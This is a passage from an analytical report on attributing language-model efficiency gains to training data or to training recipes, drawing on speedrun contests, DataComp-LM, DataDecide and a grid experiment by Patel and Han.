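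The corpus is fixed, but entrants can still choose how to use it. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes an entry that trained on only the first 2,048 tokens of each document in a batch. FineWeb documents can run to 70,000 tokens, so without this limit a single document could supply a quarter of the text in a training step. Under the contest's rules this counts as a better recipe, although it also changes the data, because the model sees different text.

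A stricter track of the contest allows changes only to the optimizer, the schedules, the initial parameter values and some other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents made about 10,000 training runs on this track in two weeks. The better agent cut the number of training steps by 2 per cent, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. Gains this small are easy to confuse with luck. When METR ran six agents on the main contest, the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting, though GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

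The speedrun measures recipes for one small model on one corpus. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to work at larger scales, and Gundlach suspects that entrants have overfitted their methods to the contest.

### More compute for the same text

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) keeps the corpus fixed but removes the time pressure. Entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest loss wins. One track allows an hour on eight chips, while another has almost no limit on compute. The starting model already followed Kim and colleagues' recipe for scarce data, with 2.7 billion parameters and very strong weight decay, and reached a loss of 3.402. Within about a week, changes such as reshuffling the text before every pass lowered the loss on the one-hour track to 3.295. On the other track, averaging the predictions of eight models brought the loss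 to 3.264, and further changes brought it to 3.126.

By 19 March 2026, Q Labs had trained an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total on 100 million tokens, and it did as well as a standard model normally would with a billion. The text is the same, so the tenfold gain comes entirely from the training recipe. Someone fitting curves to published models could easily mistake such a gain for the effect of better text. However, the recipe requires far more compute, and nobody knows whether the gain would be as large with trillions of tokens, where developers are less short of text relative to the size of their models.

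### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

Entrants in nanochat's speed contest may change the corpus as well. They aim to match GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy calculates that the cost of matching that score fell 600-fold between 2019 and January 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). His write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't quantify how much each contributed.

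Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the only complete breakdown, with a factor of 8 for data. Byrnes guessed all four factors and did not check them in detail. Data gets the largest factor because CORE tests reasoning and knowledge, and nanochat's corpus, FineWeb-Edu, should prepare a model for those much better than GPT-2's corpus.

Gundlach's estimate for data is lower. It is based on an earlier replication, in which Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 in 2024 for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 in the cost reduction to cheaper hardware and 3 to using fewer operations, which leaves a little over 2 for running the hardware more efficiently. The factor of 3 reflects both better text and less repetition. GPT-2 had probably processed about 100 billion tokens, repeating the same pages about ten times, while the replication reached its score on HellaSwag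 with fewer than 30 billion tokens in a single pass. OpenAI could have saved some of that compute in 2019 by collecting more pages of the same kind. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, contributed a factor of 2 to 4, but warns that the replication's text, FineWeb-Edu, may simply be closer to what HellaSwag tests.

Nanochat's leaderboard records one change of corpus as a separate entry. In that entry, dated 4 March 2026, switching from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix, a mixture of web text from NVIDIA, cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.37-fold speedup. In the five weeks before, a larger model with lower-precision arithmetic and then a larger batch size had together cut the time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours, a 1.10-fold speedup. On a logarithmic scale, the new corpus accounts for three quarters of the speedup between late January and early March.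 This is a short stretch of one small project, and part of ClimbMix's advantage may come from its resemblance to the CORE tasks. But the gain was measured, and it came even though FineWeb-Edu was already carefully filtered.

### Fixed training code and competing corpora

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the competition that introduced CORE and produced DCLM-Baseline, reverses the rules of the speedrun by letting entrants change the data but not the training code. Entrants competed to build the best training set by selecting from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text or mixing in other sources. The organisers defined five scales, from a model with 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. Since every entry at a given scale used the same model, code and number of tokens, differences in scores came from the text.

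The organisers built DCLM-Baseline by cleaning the pages with simple rules, removing duplicates, scoring every page with a small classifier and keeping only the top-scoring tenth. The choice of training examples for the classifier mattered a good deal, and the best ones were answers written for instruction-following models and popular explanations from a Reddit forum.

To convert such a result into a compute-equivalent gain, researchers train models of several sizes on an old corpus and plot score against compute. They then use the curve to estimate how many times as much compute a model trained on the old corpus would need to match one trained on the new corpus. Suppose models trained on the old corpus score 30 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, 35 at 10<sup>21</sup> and 40 at 10<sup>22</sup>, and a model trained on the new corpus scores 35 at 10<sup>20</sup>. The gain is 10, because the old corpus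 takes ten times as much compute to reach 35. If the old scores rose by only 2.5 points with each tenfold increase in compute, the same 5-point lead would count as a gain of 100. A new corpus can therefore show a very large gain on a test for which the old corpus was poor preparation.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no corpus experiments themselves, so they surveyed this work. They report that the claimed gain from DCLM-Baseline was about tenfold, but that most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of each other at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If developers mostly moved between those older corpora, better selection of web text would have contributed rather little before 2024.

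The best-known figure from *DataComp-LM* is that its 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, performed about as well as Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks with 6.6 times less compute. This was not a controlled comparison, and the better corpus probably explains only part of the difference in compute. Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends for a model of its size. The Chinchilla law with the refitted constants predicts a loss of 2.06 for the *DataComp-LM* model and 2.02 for Llama 3 8B. If model size and training text were balanced, lowering the loss from 2.06 to 2.02 would take only about 2.6 times the compute. So if the two models really are equally good, the corpus and any differences in recipe have to explain a factor of about 2.6, and the rest comes from Meta's decision to train a small model on so much text.

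### Whether small experiments pick the right corpus

Comparing dozens of corpora at full scale is too expensive, so developers choose between them using small models. *DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three random seeds for each combination. For every pair of corpora, it checked whether the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better model at the largest size.

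Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80 per cent of pairs. None of the eight methods that used a scaling law to extrapolate from several model sizes gave better decisions for the same compute. Predictions improved on some benchmarks when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers, because small models get many questions wrong whichever corpus they are trained on.

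Rankings are fairly stable, but one pair in five was ranked in the wrong order. A stable ranking also doesn't imply a stable gain. In the results for FineWeb-Edu, Gundlach sees a large saving early in training, then a stretch in which the better corpus saves a roughly constant number of tokens, then one in which the saving grows. As runs get longer, a constant saving soon becomes unimportant in proportion to the total. Saving 20 billion tokens cuts a run from 30 billion to 10 billion, a gain of 3 times, but cuts a run from 300 billion to 280 billion, a gain of 1.07 times.

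### When the best text runs out

Both *DataComp-LM* and *DataDecide* trained models only at scales where even a strict filter leaves plenty of text. The largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and a filter that discards nine tenths of the web may not leave enough text for them.

Under the Chinchilla law, if each token of a filtered corpus is worth *q* unfiltered ones, a developer can reach the same loss with the same model and *D*/*q* filtered tokens instead of *D* unfiltered ones. Since *C* ≈ 6*ND*, compute also falls by a factor of *q*. This gain is the same at every scale, but only until the developer runs out of filtered text and has to repeat it.

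Suppose the unfiltered pool has 10 trillion tokens, and a strict filter keeps 1 trillion that are each worth 3 unfiltered tokens. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, with *R*\* set to 15, gives the value of repeated text. The table shows the equivalent of each choice in trillions of fresh unfiltered tokens.

| Tokens processed (trillions) | Strict filter | No filter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
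| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 23.3 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 44.7 | 37.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 47.9 | 77.7 | 0.6 |

A filter that triples the value of text in a small experiment is barely worth using at 40 trillion tokens and does harm at 100 trillion. It would start to do harm at a smaller token count if repeated text loses its value as quickly as Chai and Xiong found. In practice, a developer would loosen the filter long before it did harm, but the gain would still shrink.

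Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, with models that learn to match images to captions. They sorted web data into groups by quality and estimated how useful each group's examples are at first and how many repetitions it takes for that usefulness to halve. These estimates let them predict which combination of groups would work best for a given amount of compute without training on every combination. Keeping only the highest-quality examples worked best with little compute, but adding worse ones helped when there was more, because a new mediocre example improved the model more than an excellent one that had already been repeated many times. Models trained for long enough on a strictly filtered set performed worse than models trained on unfiltered data.

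For language models, the clearest evidence comes from *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a corpus from NVIDIA. Its developers objected that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline discard about 90 per cent of their source text, which makes them poorly suited to runs of 15 trillion tokens. They combined several classifiers, relaxed the rule-based filters and had a model rephrase some of the pages. The full corpus matched DCLM-Baseline on MMLU and had four times as many distinct tokens of real text. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, a small high-quality part of the corpus beat DCLM-Baseline by 5.6 points, so the best corpus for a short run was again a more selective one. But some of the text is machine-written, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

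The gain from better data could also increase with scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that theorists generally expect the corpus to influence the exponent of a scaling law, and that one study found loss could fall exponentially with the amount of data if researchers discarded the right examples. If that held for large language models, small experiments would understate data's contribution. At the frontier, though, the shortage of good text works against this effect.

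Researchers have begun to write quality into the scaling law itself. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, proposed

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/(*D*<sup>β</sup>*Q*<sup>γ</sup>)

where *Q* is the quality of the corpus. The new factor is equivalent to multiplying the number of tokens by *Q*<sup>γ/β</sup>, so in this law the gain from quality is the same at every scale, and repetition has to be handled separately. The law fitted their experiments well, and moderate damage to the text cost the models less than one might expect. It seems to solve the problem of telling better text from better algorithms, since quality now has a term of its own. But the researchers knew *Q* because they had set it themselves, by adding controlled amounts of noise to the training data. A developer who wants to compare the web pages behind GPT-2 with FineWeb-Edu has no such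 number, and has to train models on both to find out.

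## Experiments that cross old and new data with old and new recipes

Training models on two corpora with a single recipe shows which corpus suits that recipe. The benefit of the better corpus might be larger or smaller with another recipe. To find out, researchers have to train at least four models, one for each combination of an old or new recipe with an old or new corpus. Researchers who change one thing at a time usually train only three of these.

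The fourth model, which combines the new data and the new recipe, can change the division of credit, and its score can't be inferred from the other three. Suppose, as before, that a model trained with the old recipe on the old corpus scores 40, new data alone raises the score to 50 and a new recipe alone raises it to 46. If the two improvements are independent, a model with both should score 56. A score of 60 would mean that the new recipe gains more from the new data than the old recipe does, and data's Shapley share would be 60 per cent. A score of 51 would mean that the two improvements mostly fix the same weaknesses, and data's share would be 68 per cent.

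In 2025, Millidge proposed testing each combination of old and new data with old and new recipes, perhaps using the Pile as the 2022 corpus and Qwen3's training set as the 2025 one. Millidge expected most of the gain to come from the data. Outsiders cannot run that exact test because Alibaba has not released Qwen3's corpus, but they can run a similar one with public corpora and recipes.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

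In September 2026, Patel and Han published a grid built from public recipes and corpora. For every year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one recipe and one corpus to represent the state of open research. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Over those years, developers improved the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, adopted the SwiGLU activation function and rotary encoding of word order, moved and simplified the steps that rescale signals between layers, and found better starting values for the parameters. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose developers trained a classifier to predict which web pages would improve a model.

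Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, each about 3.16 times the previous one. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has that much text without repetition. The grid therefore compares corpora almost entirely by how well their developers chose the text, and the much greater size of the newer corpora hardly matters.

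All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer, took in 2,048 tokens at a time and processed 262,144 tokens per training step. For each recipe, corpus and budget, Patel and Han looked for the split of compute between parameters and tokens that gave the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. Since these losses are not comparable between corpora, they judged the finished models by OLMES, a combination of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

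An old recipe can look worse than it is if its settings are wrong for the experiment. Patel and Han concentrated on the learning rate, which they considered the most important setting. They tried different values at five combinations of model size and training length, then fitted a formula for the best rate at other combinations. For OLMo-2, they used the values Ai2 had published for small models. They checked that the chosen rates were at or near the best at 3.16 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. They did not tune the other settings as thoroughly.

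Patel and Han calculated compute-equivalent gain by dividing the compute budget used with an older corpus or recipe by the smallest budget with which the newer one reached the same score. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes. The newest corpus therefore needed only about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to match the oldest, and the newest recipe needed about 2.7 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

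### Comparing a gain of 12 with a gain of 3.7

Patel and Han summarise this result by saying that 3.24 times more efficiency gains came from data than from recipes. The figure is 12.0 divided by 3.7, and it exaggerates data's lead because efficiency gains multiply from year to year, so the ratio between two of them grows with the length of the period. At the same average rates, the ratio would be 1.22 over one year, 1.8 over three and 3.24 over six, although data's relative importance would not change.

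Comparing logarithms avoids this problem. The natural logarithm of 12.0 is 2.48 and that of 3.7 is 1.31, so on a log scale data's gain is about 1.9 times the recipes' gain over any period. Data's gain is still larger, but by much less than "3.24 times more" suggests.

### Data counted first or last

If the two gains were independent and multiplied, the newest recipe on the newest corpus would be about 44 times as efficient as the oldest recipe on the oldest corpus. Patel and Han also measured the joint gain directly and found that efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. That is about 15-fold over six years, or about a third of the multiplied estimate.

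As a result, each improvement contributes much less if it is counted second. Starting from the 2019 pair, better data contributes a factor of 12, but only about 4 if the recipe has already improved. Better recipes contribute a factor of 3.7 if they come first and about 1.25 if they come second. The table gives the geometric mean of each improvement's two factors, so that the two means multiply to 15.

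| Improvement | Gain if counted first | Gain if counted second | Shapley average | Share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 72% |
| Better recipes | 3.7 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 28% |

Someone could use the same three measurements to credit data with 92 per cent of the joint gain by counting it first, or with 52 per cent by counting it last. The calculation measures each separate gain from the 2019 pair. Measuring the data gain with the 2025 recipe, and the recipe gain with the 2025 data, would swap the "first" and "second" columns but leave the averages and shares unchanged.

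The Shapley split doesn't depend much on the joint gain. Patel and Han give a range of one standard deviation either way for the joint rate, from 1.49 to 1.65 a year, which compounds to between 11-fold and 20-fold over six years. Data's share is about 75 per cent at the lower end and 70 per cent at the upper end, and it would be 66 per cent if the gains multiplied to 44. The value of improving the recipe after the data is much less certain, because if the joint gain was only 11-fold, the newest recipe added nothing to the newest corpus.

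### Why the joint gain is smaller than the product

A shortfall also appeared when Gundlach and colleagues combined changes to the recipe, so shortfalls may be common. They may arise because better recipes and better text partly fix the same problems. For example, a more stable optimizer may help less if the corpus contains fewer broken pages. But three other causes would produce a shortfall even without such an overlap.

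Noise is the simplest explanation for the gap between 44 and 15. The ranges for the yearly rates are 1.45 to 1.57 for data and 1.19 to 1.29 for recipes. If the errors in the separate and joint gains were independent, the gap would be a little over two standard deviations, which is unlikely to be luck alone. But the errors are not independent, because the comparisons share some runs. Patel and Han also expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars. Their method uses the first point at which a curve reaches the reference score, so on a noisy curve one lucky run can make that point come too early and inflate the gain.

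The gains may also apply to different amounts of compute, which matters if they depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. The new corpus reduces the compute needed from 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The new recipe's saving then applies to a run of that smaller size, where it may be less than the 3.7-fold gain at 10<sup>19</sup>.

This probably explains only part of the shortfall. For it to explain everything, the recipes' gain would have to fall from 3.7 to 1.25 when compute falls twelvefold, which is equivalent to growing about 2.7-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. That is faster than the 2.4-fold growth Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. They found that the advantage of newer transformers over older ones hardly grew at all. The comparison is not exact, though, because they measured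 loss instead of benchmark scores.

Finally, the effects of data and recipes can add up perfectly when researchers measure them in points on a test and still fail to multiply when they convert them into compute. Consider these invented scores:

| Pair | Score at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old corpus | 30 | 3 | 1 |
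| Old recipe, new corpus | 34 | 4 | 10 |
| New recipe, old corpus | 32 | 4 | 3.2 |
| New recipe, new corpus | 36 | 5 | 16 |

At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the new corpus adds 4 points with either recipe, and the new recipe adds 2 points on either corpus. At every other budget too, the combined effect on the score is the sum of the two separate effects. But the separate compute gains multiply to 32, twice the joint gain of 16, because the score of the new corpus with the new recipe rises fastest with compute. It therefore also falls fastest as the budget is cut, and soon reaches the old score of 30.

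Patel and Han conclude from the scores that data and recipes are mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, they fitted a formula made up of an average, an effect for each recipe and an effect for each corpus, and it explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. This is decent evidence that newer corpora help old recipes too and that no recipe needed a particular corpus to work, but it does not show that the gains multiply when measured in compute.

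The 88 per cent figure also has weaknesses. The formula has 13 adjustable numbers for 49 scores, so it would explain some of the variation even if the scores were random. Patel and Han used at least three random seeds for each point on their compute curves but only one for each cell of the grid, so the remaining 12 per cent mixes real interactions with random variation between runs. A strong interaction between only the newest recipe and the newest corpus would affect one cell in 49 and barely change the percentage.

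*The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) shows how misleading single runs can be, although it studies fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, not pretraining. With the amount of data fixed, the three differences between recipes that it tested were all too small to distinguish from noise. When researchers compare two recipes with one run each, they need to see a difference more than four times as large to trust it if they picked the recipe because it did best in a search, rather than choosing it in advance. The corners of Patel and Han's grid are reasonably safe from this problem because they were chosen by date. There is much less reason to trust a cell picked because it was the most striking in the grid.

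*DataDecide*, which also used OLMES, averaged three seeds for each corpus at its largest size before deciding which was best. Doing the same for the whole grid would take little compute at this scale and would show how much of the 12 per cent is noise.

### Whether the tests favoured newer corpora

The questions in OLMES are in ordinary English, and many resemble school exam questions, so part of the 12-fold gain may reflect a closer match between the newer corpora and the test. This match can matter a lot. The Pile, for example, came out after OpenWebText but did much worse in the grid, which Patel and Han attribute to its contents, including research papers, computer code, legal opinions, patents and parliamentary proceedings. The Pile might well have done better than OpenWebText on tests of programming or law. Patel and Han acknowledge that other benchmarks, such as ones for coding, could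 give very different numbers.

With the Pile as the old corpus, as Millidge suggested for 2022, the gain from data would have been even larger than 12. The Pile's developers wanted variety rather than high scores on multiple-choice questions, so the larger gain would not mean that text became less useful between OpenWebText and the Pile.

Leakage could also have inflated the gain. Test questions circulate on the web, and corpora built from later crawls are more likely to contain them. MMLU, one of the benchmarks in OLMES, dates from 2020, so OpenWebText could not have contained pages that discuss it. Leakage would raise the scores of models trained on a newer corpus with any recipe, so the additive formula would count the increase as a genuine effect of data.

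Patel and Han could check for both problems by giving every model the same 30 million tokens of practice questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for MMLU. For a model with 290 million parameters, this would take only about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, half a per cent of the largest compute budget in the grid. If the gain from data fell from 12 to 3 after equal practice, most of the original gain would have come from preparation for the test. The procedure would also remove some useful learning, so it is best to report both figures.

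One reader of Patel and Han's post objected that they should have compared the models by "generative perplexity" or something similar, which usually means having each model write some text and measuring how well another model predicts it. This test avoids multiple-choice questions, but its result would depend on the second model's training data. Patel and Han could instead report every model's loss on the same set of texts, including fiction, code and forum posts. The losses would be comparable because all the models in the grid share a tokenizer, and no new training would be needed. This wouldn't produce a single measure of each corpus's quality, but readers could see which kinds of text the newer corpora help with and which they make worse.

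By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a replication of the full grid. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* offers a rough outside check on the joint gain. It compares families of published models, including Gopher from 2021 and Cerebras-GPT from 2023, with each family trained using one recipe at several sizes. On HellaSwag, it finds a compute multiplier of more than 10 without distillation or synthetic data. That is close to the 15-fold joint gain, but the period and the test are different. Because it compares whole families, it also can't show how much of the gain came from data and how much from recipes.

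### Which recipe represents 2025

The gains also depend on which recipes and corpora represent each year. Patel and Han say that they picked typical ones and do not claim to have found the best. For instance, OLMo-2 does not use the Muon optimizer, which the same forum comment credits with a gain of about 2. If a 2025 recipe with Muon had been twice as efficient as OLMo-2's, the gain from recipes would have been 7.4. The logarithm of the gain from data would then be 1.2 times that of the gain from recipes, down from 1.9 times.

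The NanoGPT speedrun points the same way. Its 31-fold speedup on a fixed corpus is larger than the whole gain from data in Patel and Han's grid. It isn't a fair replacement for their figure of 3.7 for the gain from recipes, because the contest measures loss on one corpus, its techniques may suit only that task, and some of the records date from 2026. But it shows that recipes could have contributed far more at this scale. OLMo-2's developers wanted a recipe that would work for much larger models, and had no reason to optimise it for runs of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

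UltraFineWeb may not be the best corpus either. In nanochat's contest, changing from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix produced a 1.37-fold speedup, so searching for the best small-scale corpus might raise the gain from data as well. The grid estimates how much typical open corpora and recipes improved, but it can't give an upper limit for either.

### Recipes that make large runs possible

Patel and Han reject the conclusion that work on models mattered little. They argue that it helped mainly by letting developers use far more compute, and that saving compute in small runs was a secondary benefit. They link to an essay in which Millidge, who had bet on data, makes the same argument about architectures.

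In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), Millidge writes that architecture research mainly removes obstacles to larger runs. One example is QK-norm, which OLMo-2 uses. A transformer computes how much attention one token should pay to another by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key, entry by entry, adding up the products, and putting the sum through an exponential function. The queries and keys tend to grow during training. The exponential magnifies the differences between the sums until the chip's low-precision arithmetic can no longer represent the results, and training becomes unstable. The problem is worse in larger models because each sum has more terms. QK-norm prevents it by rescaling the queries and keys. It hardly changes the loss of a small model, but Millidge considers it vital for training a large one.

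Mixture-of-experts designs also make larger models possible. According to Millidge, the largest models of this kind have about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the largest models without the design. Other changes reduce how much memory a model has to read for each new token, which makes long documents practical to work with. In Patel and Han's experiments, no model took in more than 2,048 tokens at a time, and the efficiency measure did not include the resources needed to run the finished model. Llama 3's main change to attention, which makes the model more efficient to run, therefore couldn't show up as a gain.

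Davidson notes that some innovations make small models worse and only help at greater scale. The grid has one odd result in the opposite direction, where the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model, beat GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but did worse at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Patel and Han suspect noise in OLMES, since the NeoX recipe still had a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu text. They had to extrapolate beyond their largest budget to calculate the NeoX recipe's gain.

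A compute-equivalent gain can't really express the benefit of making a run possible. If a large model trained with the old recipe becomes unstable and can't reach a certain score with any amount of compute, the gain from the new recipe has no finite value. Patel and Han saw a mild case of this when their version of GPT-3's recipe was unstable in training on the Pile.

Millidge's argument is plausible, but it doesn't give a number that could replace 3.7. Researchers could test it by repeating the corner cells with larger budgets. Millidge's intuition is that obstacles to scaling usually begin as small inefficiencies and grow with the size of the run. If so, the gain from newer recipes should rise steadily with the budget, well before the old recipes stop working altogether.

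Patel and Han expect the gain from data to shrink in larger models. They suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can train on it and still learn what is useful. They also suggest that strict filtering leaves too little text for the longest runs. If either argument is right, the data share of 72 per cent is too high for the largest models. Both arguments are still conjectures about runs thousands or millions of times larger than those in the grid.

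The grid may also miss some of the progress. It shows a 15-fold gain, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which Patel and Han round to threefold a year, implies a gain of more than 700-fold over six years. Patel and Han attribute the difference to the small scale, the short texts, the fixed tokenizer, their choice of recipes and corpora, and the test. The 700-fold figure is also very uncertain, so the difference can't be assigned to either recipes or data.

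### Progress outside the grid

All the models in the grid are base models, and the newest recipe and corpus date from 2025. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discuss the log-perplexity figures OpenAI published for 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The grid can't explain this acceleration because it doesn't include OpenAI's corpora and recipes from 2026, and the 72 per cent share for data between 2019 and 2025 may not apply after that.

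Patel and Han also leave out post-training, although they say many of the past two years' gains came from reinforcement learning. A grid for reinforcement learning would probably look quite different, because the checkable problems and the learning algorithm are of little use without each other.

In an extreme case, a model scores 40 with neither the problems nor the algorithm, 40 with only one of them, and 60 with both. If they are added one at a time, whichever is added second gets credit for all 20 points. The Shapley value gives each of them 10, regardless of how much effort or money went into either. When the two depend on each other this strongly, an equal split shows only that both were necessary. The shares are more informative in pretraining, where newer corpora also improved results with old recipes.

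### The cost of a larger grid

Repeating the experiment with more compute would test whether the gain from recipes grows and the gain from data shrinks. This requires only the four corners of the 49-combination grid, or 12 runs with three seeds each. The table assumes 20 tokens per parameter and H100 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. The prices assume $3 per chip-hour, roughly what nanochat's $73 run implies.

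| FLOP per run | Parameters | Tokens | Passes through OpenWebText | H100-hours for 12 runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 290 million | 5.8 billion | 0.6 | 83 | $250 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 910 million | 18 billion | 2 | 830 | $2,500 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 6 | 8,300 | $25,000 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 9.1 billion | 183 billion | 20 | 83,000 | $250,000 |
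| 10<sup>26</sup> | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 2,000 | 830 million | $2.5 billion |

At 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each, the 12 runs would take 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or about 80,000 H100-hours, which is realistic for a well-funded research group. A single entry at the largest scale of *DataComp-LM* took about as much compute as one of these runs. The actual total would be higher, since researchers also need smaller runs to convert scores into compute. Repeating the 12 runs at every half-step down in compute would add nearly half to the total, and searching for good learning rates and model sizes would add more. Filling all 49 cells at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, with one seed each, would take about 340,000 H100-hours.

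Running the four corners with a thousand times the compute of the existing grid would show directly whether newer transformer recipes improve relative to older ones as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to about that much compute from tiny models.

At the larger budget, the size of a corpus matters as well as its quality. OpenWebText is so small that a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would go through it about 20 times. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, 20 passes over a corpus help only about as much as fresh text 12 times its size, and later experiments suggest even less. The newer corpora would then do better partly because they are bigger, whereas at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP they do better only because their text is better chosen. Patel and Han expect even the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales because it is bigger.

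Repetition would also change which recipe is best, since Kim and colleagues found that repeated text needs much stronger weight decay. An old recipe with its original settings would overfit OpenWebText, and retuning it would in effect add a newer technique. Researchers could avoid this problem by applying the 2019 selection rule to a larger crawl to collect more pages that Reddit users linked to. They could then give every run enough fresh text to measure the effect of quality alone, and train on the original OpenWebText separately to measure the effect of having too little text.

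At the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of the largest recent training runs, each run in the grid would take about 70 million H100-hours, as much as a flagship model, and even one run for each corner would cost over $800 million. Runs with the old data or the old recipe would also make little sense at this scale. Training on OpenWebText would take about 2,000 passes over the dataset, and GPT-2's recipe might not train a model with 910 billion parameters at all. If a run needs both the new data and the new recipe to succeed, the Shapley value would split the credit equally between them, as it does between the problems and the algorithm in reinforcement learning.

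Comparing neighbouring generations would be cheaper and easier to interpret. A developer could cross its current recipe and corpus with those from six months earlier, using about a hundredth of the compute of its largest run. None of the four combinations would fail, because the old pair was recently in use at a similar scale. Over several years, the developer could multiply the gains from each step, much as economists link yearly price indexes. Davidson guesses that AI companies already measure algorithmic progress every few months and has asked them to publish data on it. To separate the contribution of data, they would need two more runs each time, one replacing only the recipe and one replacing only the corpus.

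## Separating what people supplied from what machines selected or wrote

Even with those extra runs, a developer would learn only the total effect of its new corpus. People wrote most of the text, but software selected it, cleaned it and sometimes rewrote it, and comparing two finished corpora doesn't show how much of an improvement came from each.

### When an algorithm makes the corpus

FineWeb-Edu consists of human writing selected by an algorithm. Its pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that goes back to 2008. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that rates pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, using judgements from a large language model, Llama 3 70B. The selection standard therefore came from a model that had itself learned from human text.

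How much credit the classifier gets depends on the baseline. It accounts for the whole gain over a model trained on the unfiltered archive, but nearly all of the gain over an untrained model is due to the people who wrote the pages, because without them the classifier would have had nothing to select.

The same ambiguity affects the 12-fold data gain in Patel and Han's grid, which came almost entirely from better-chosen text. Most of the grid's corpora are selections from Common Crawl, so little of the gain came from people writing more.

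Strict filtering hurts performance when good text runs out, and with enough compute any filtering may. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of it. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each of the six datasets for many epochs, and looked for the lowest loss each dataset could produce at each level of compute. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with the most compute. To benefit from the unfiltered text, a model had to be large as well as trained for a long time, and the smallest models seemed unlikely ever to benefit.

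They also added pages from outside the sample with all the words in random order. Given enough training, models with 330 million parameters did better with most of these additions than without them. A shuffled page still shows that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together, so even text that every filter would reject can contain information that people supplied.

A good classifier still contributes a lot at present compute budgets, so these results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so models trained on it had to repeat the same few pages an extreme number of times. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training without a filter could become the best choice at around 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, some 10,000 times the compute of the largest recent runs. They extrapolated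 this from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. The classifier contributes by saving compute, and that saving could disappear as compute grows.

### Dependence, marginal value and growth share

People who disagree about how much human data matters are often talking about different quantities:

- **Dependence** is how much worse a model would be without any human-supplied data.
- **Marginal value** is how much worse it would be without the last portion of that data, such as a tenth.
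- **Growth share** is the part of the improvement between two dates that came from growth in human-supplied data.

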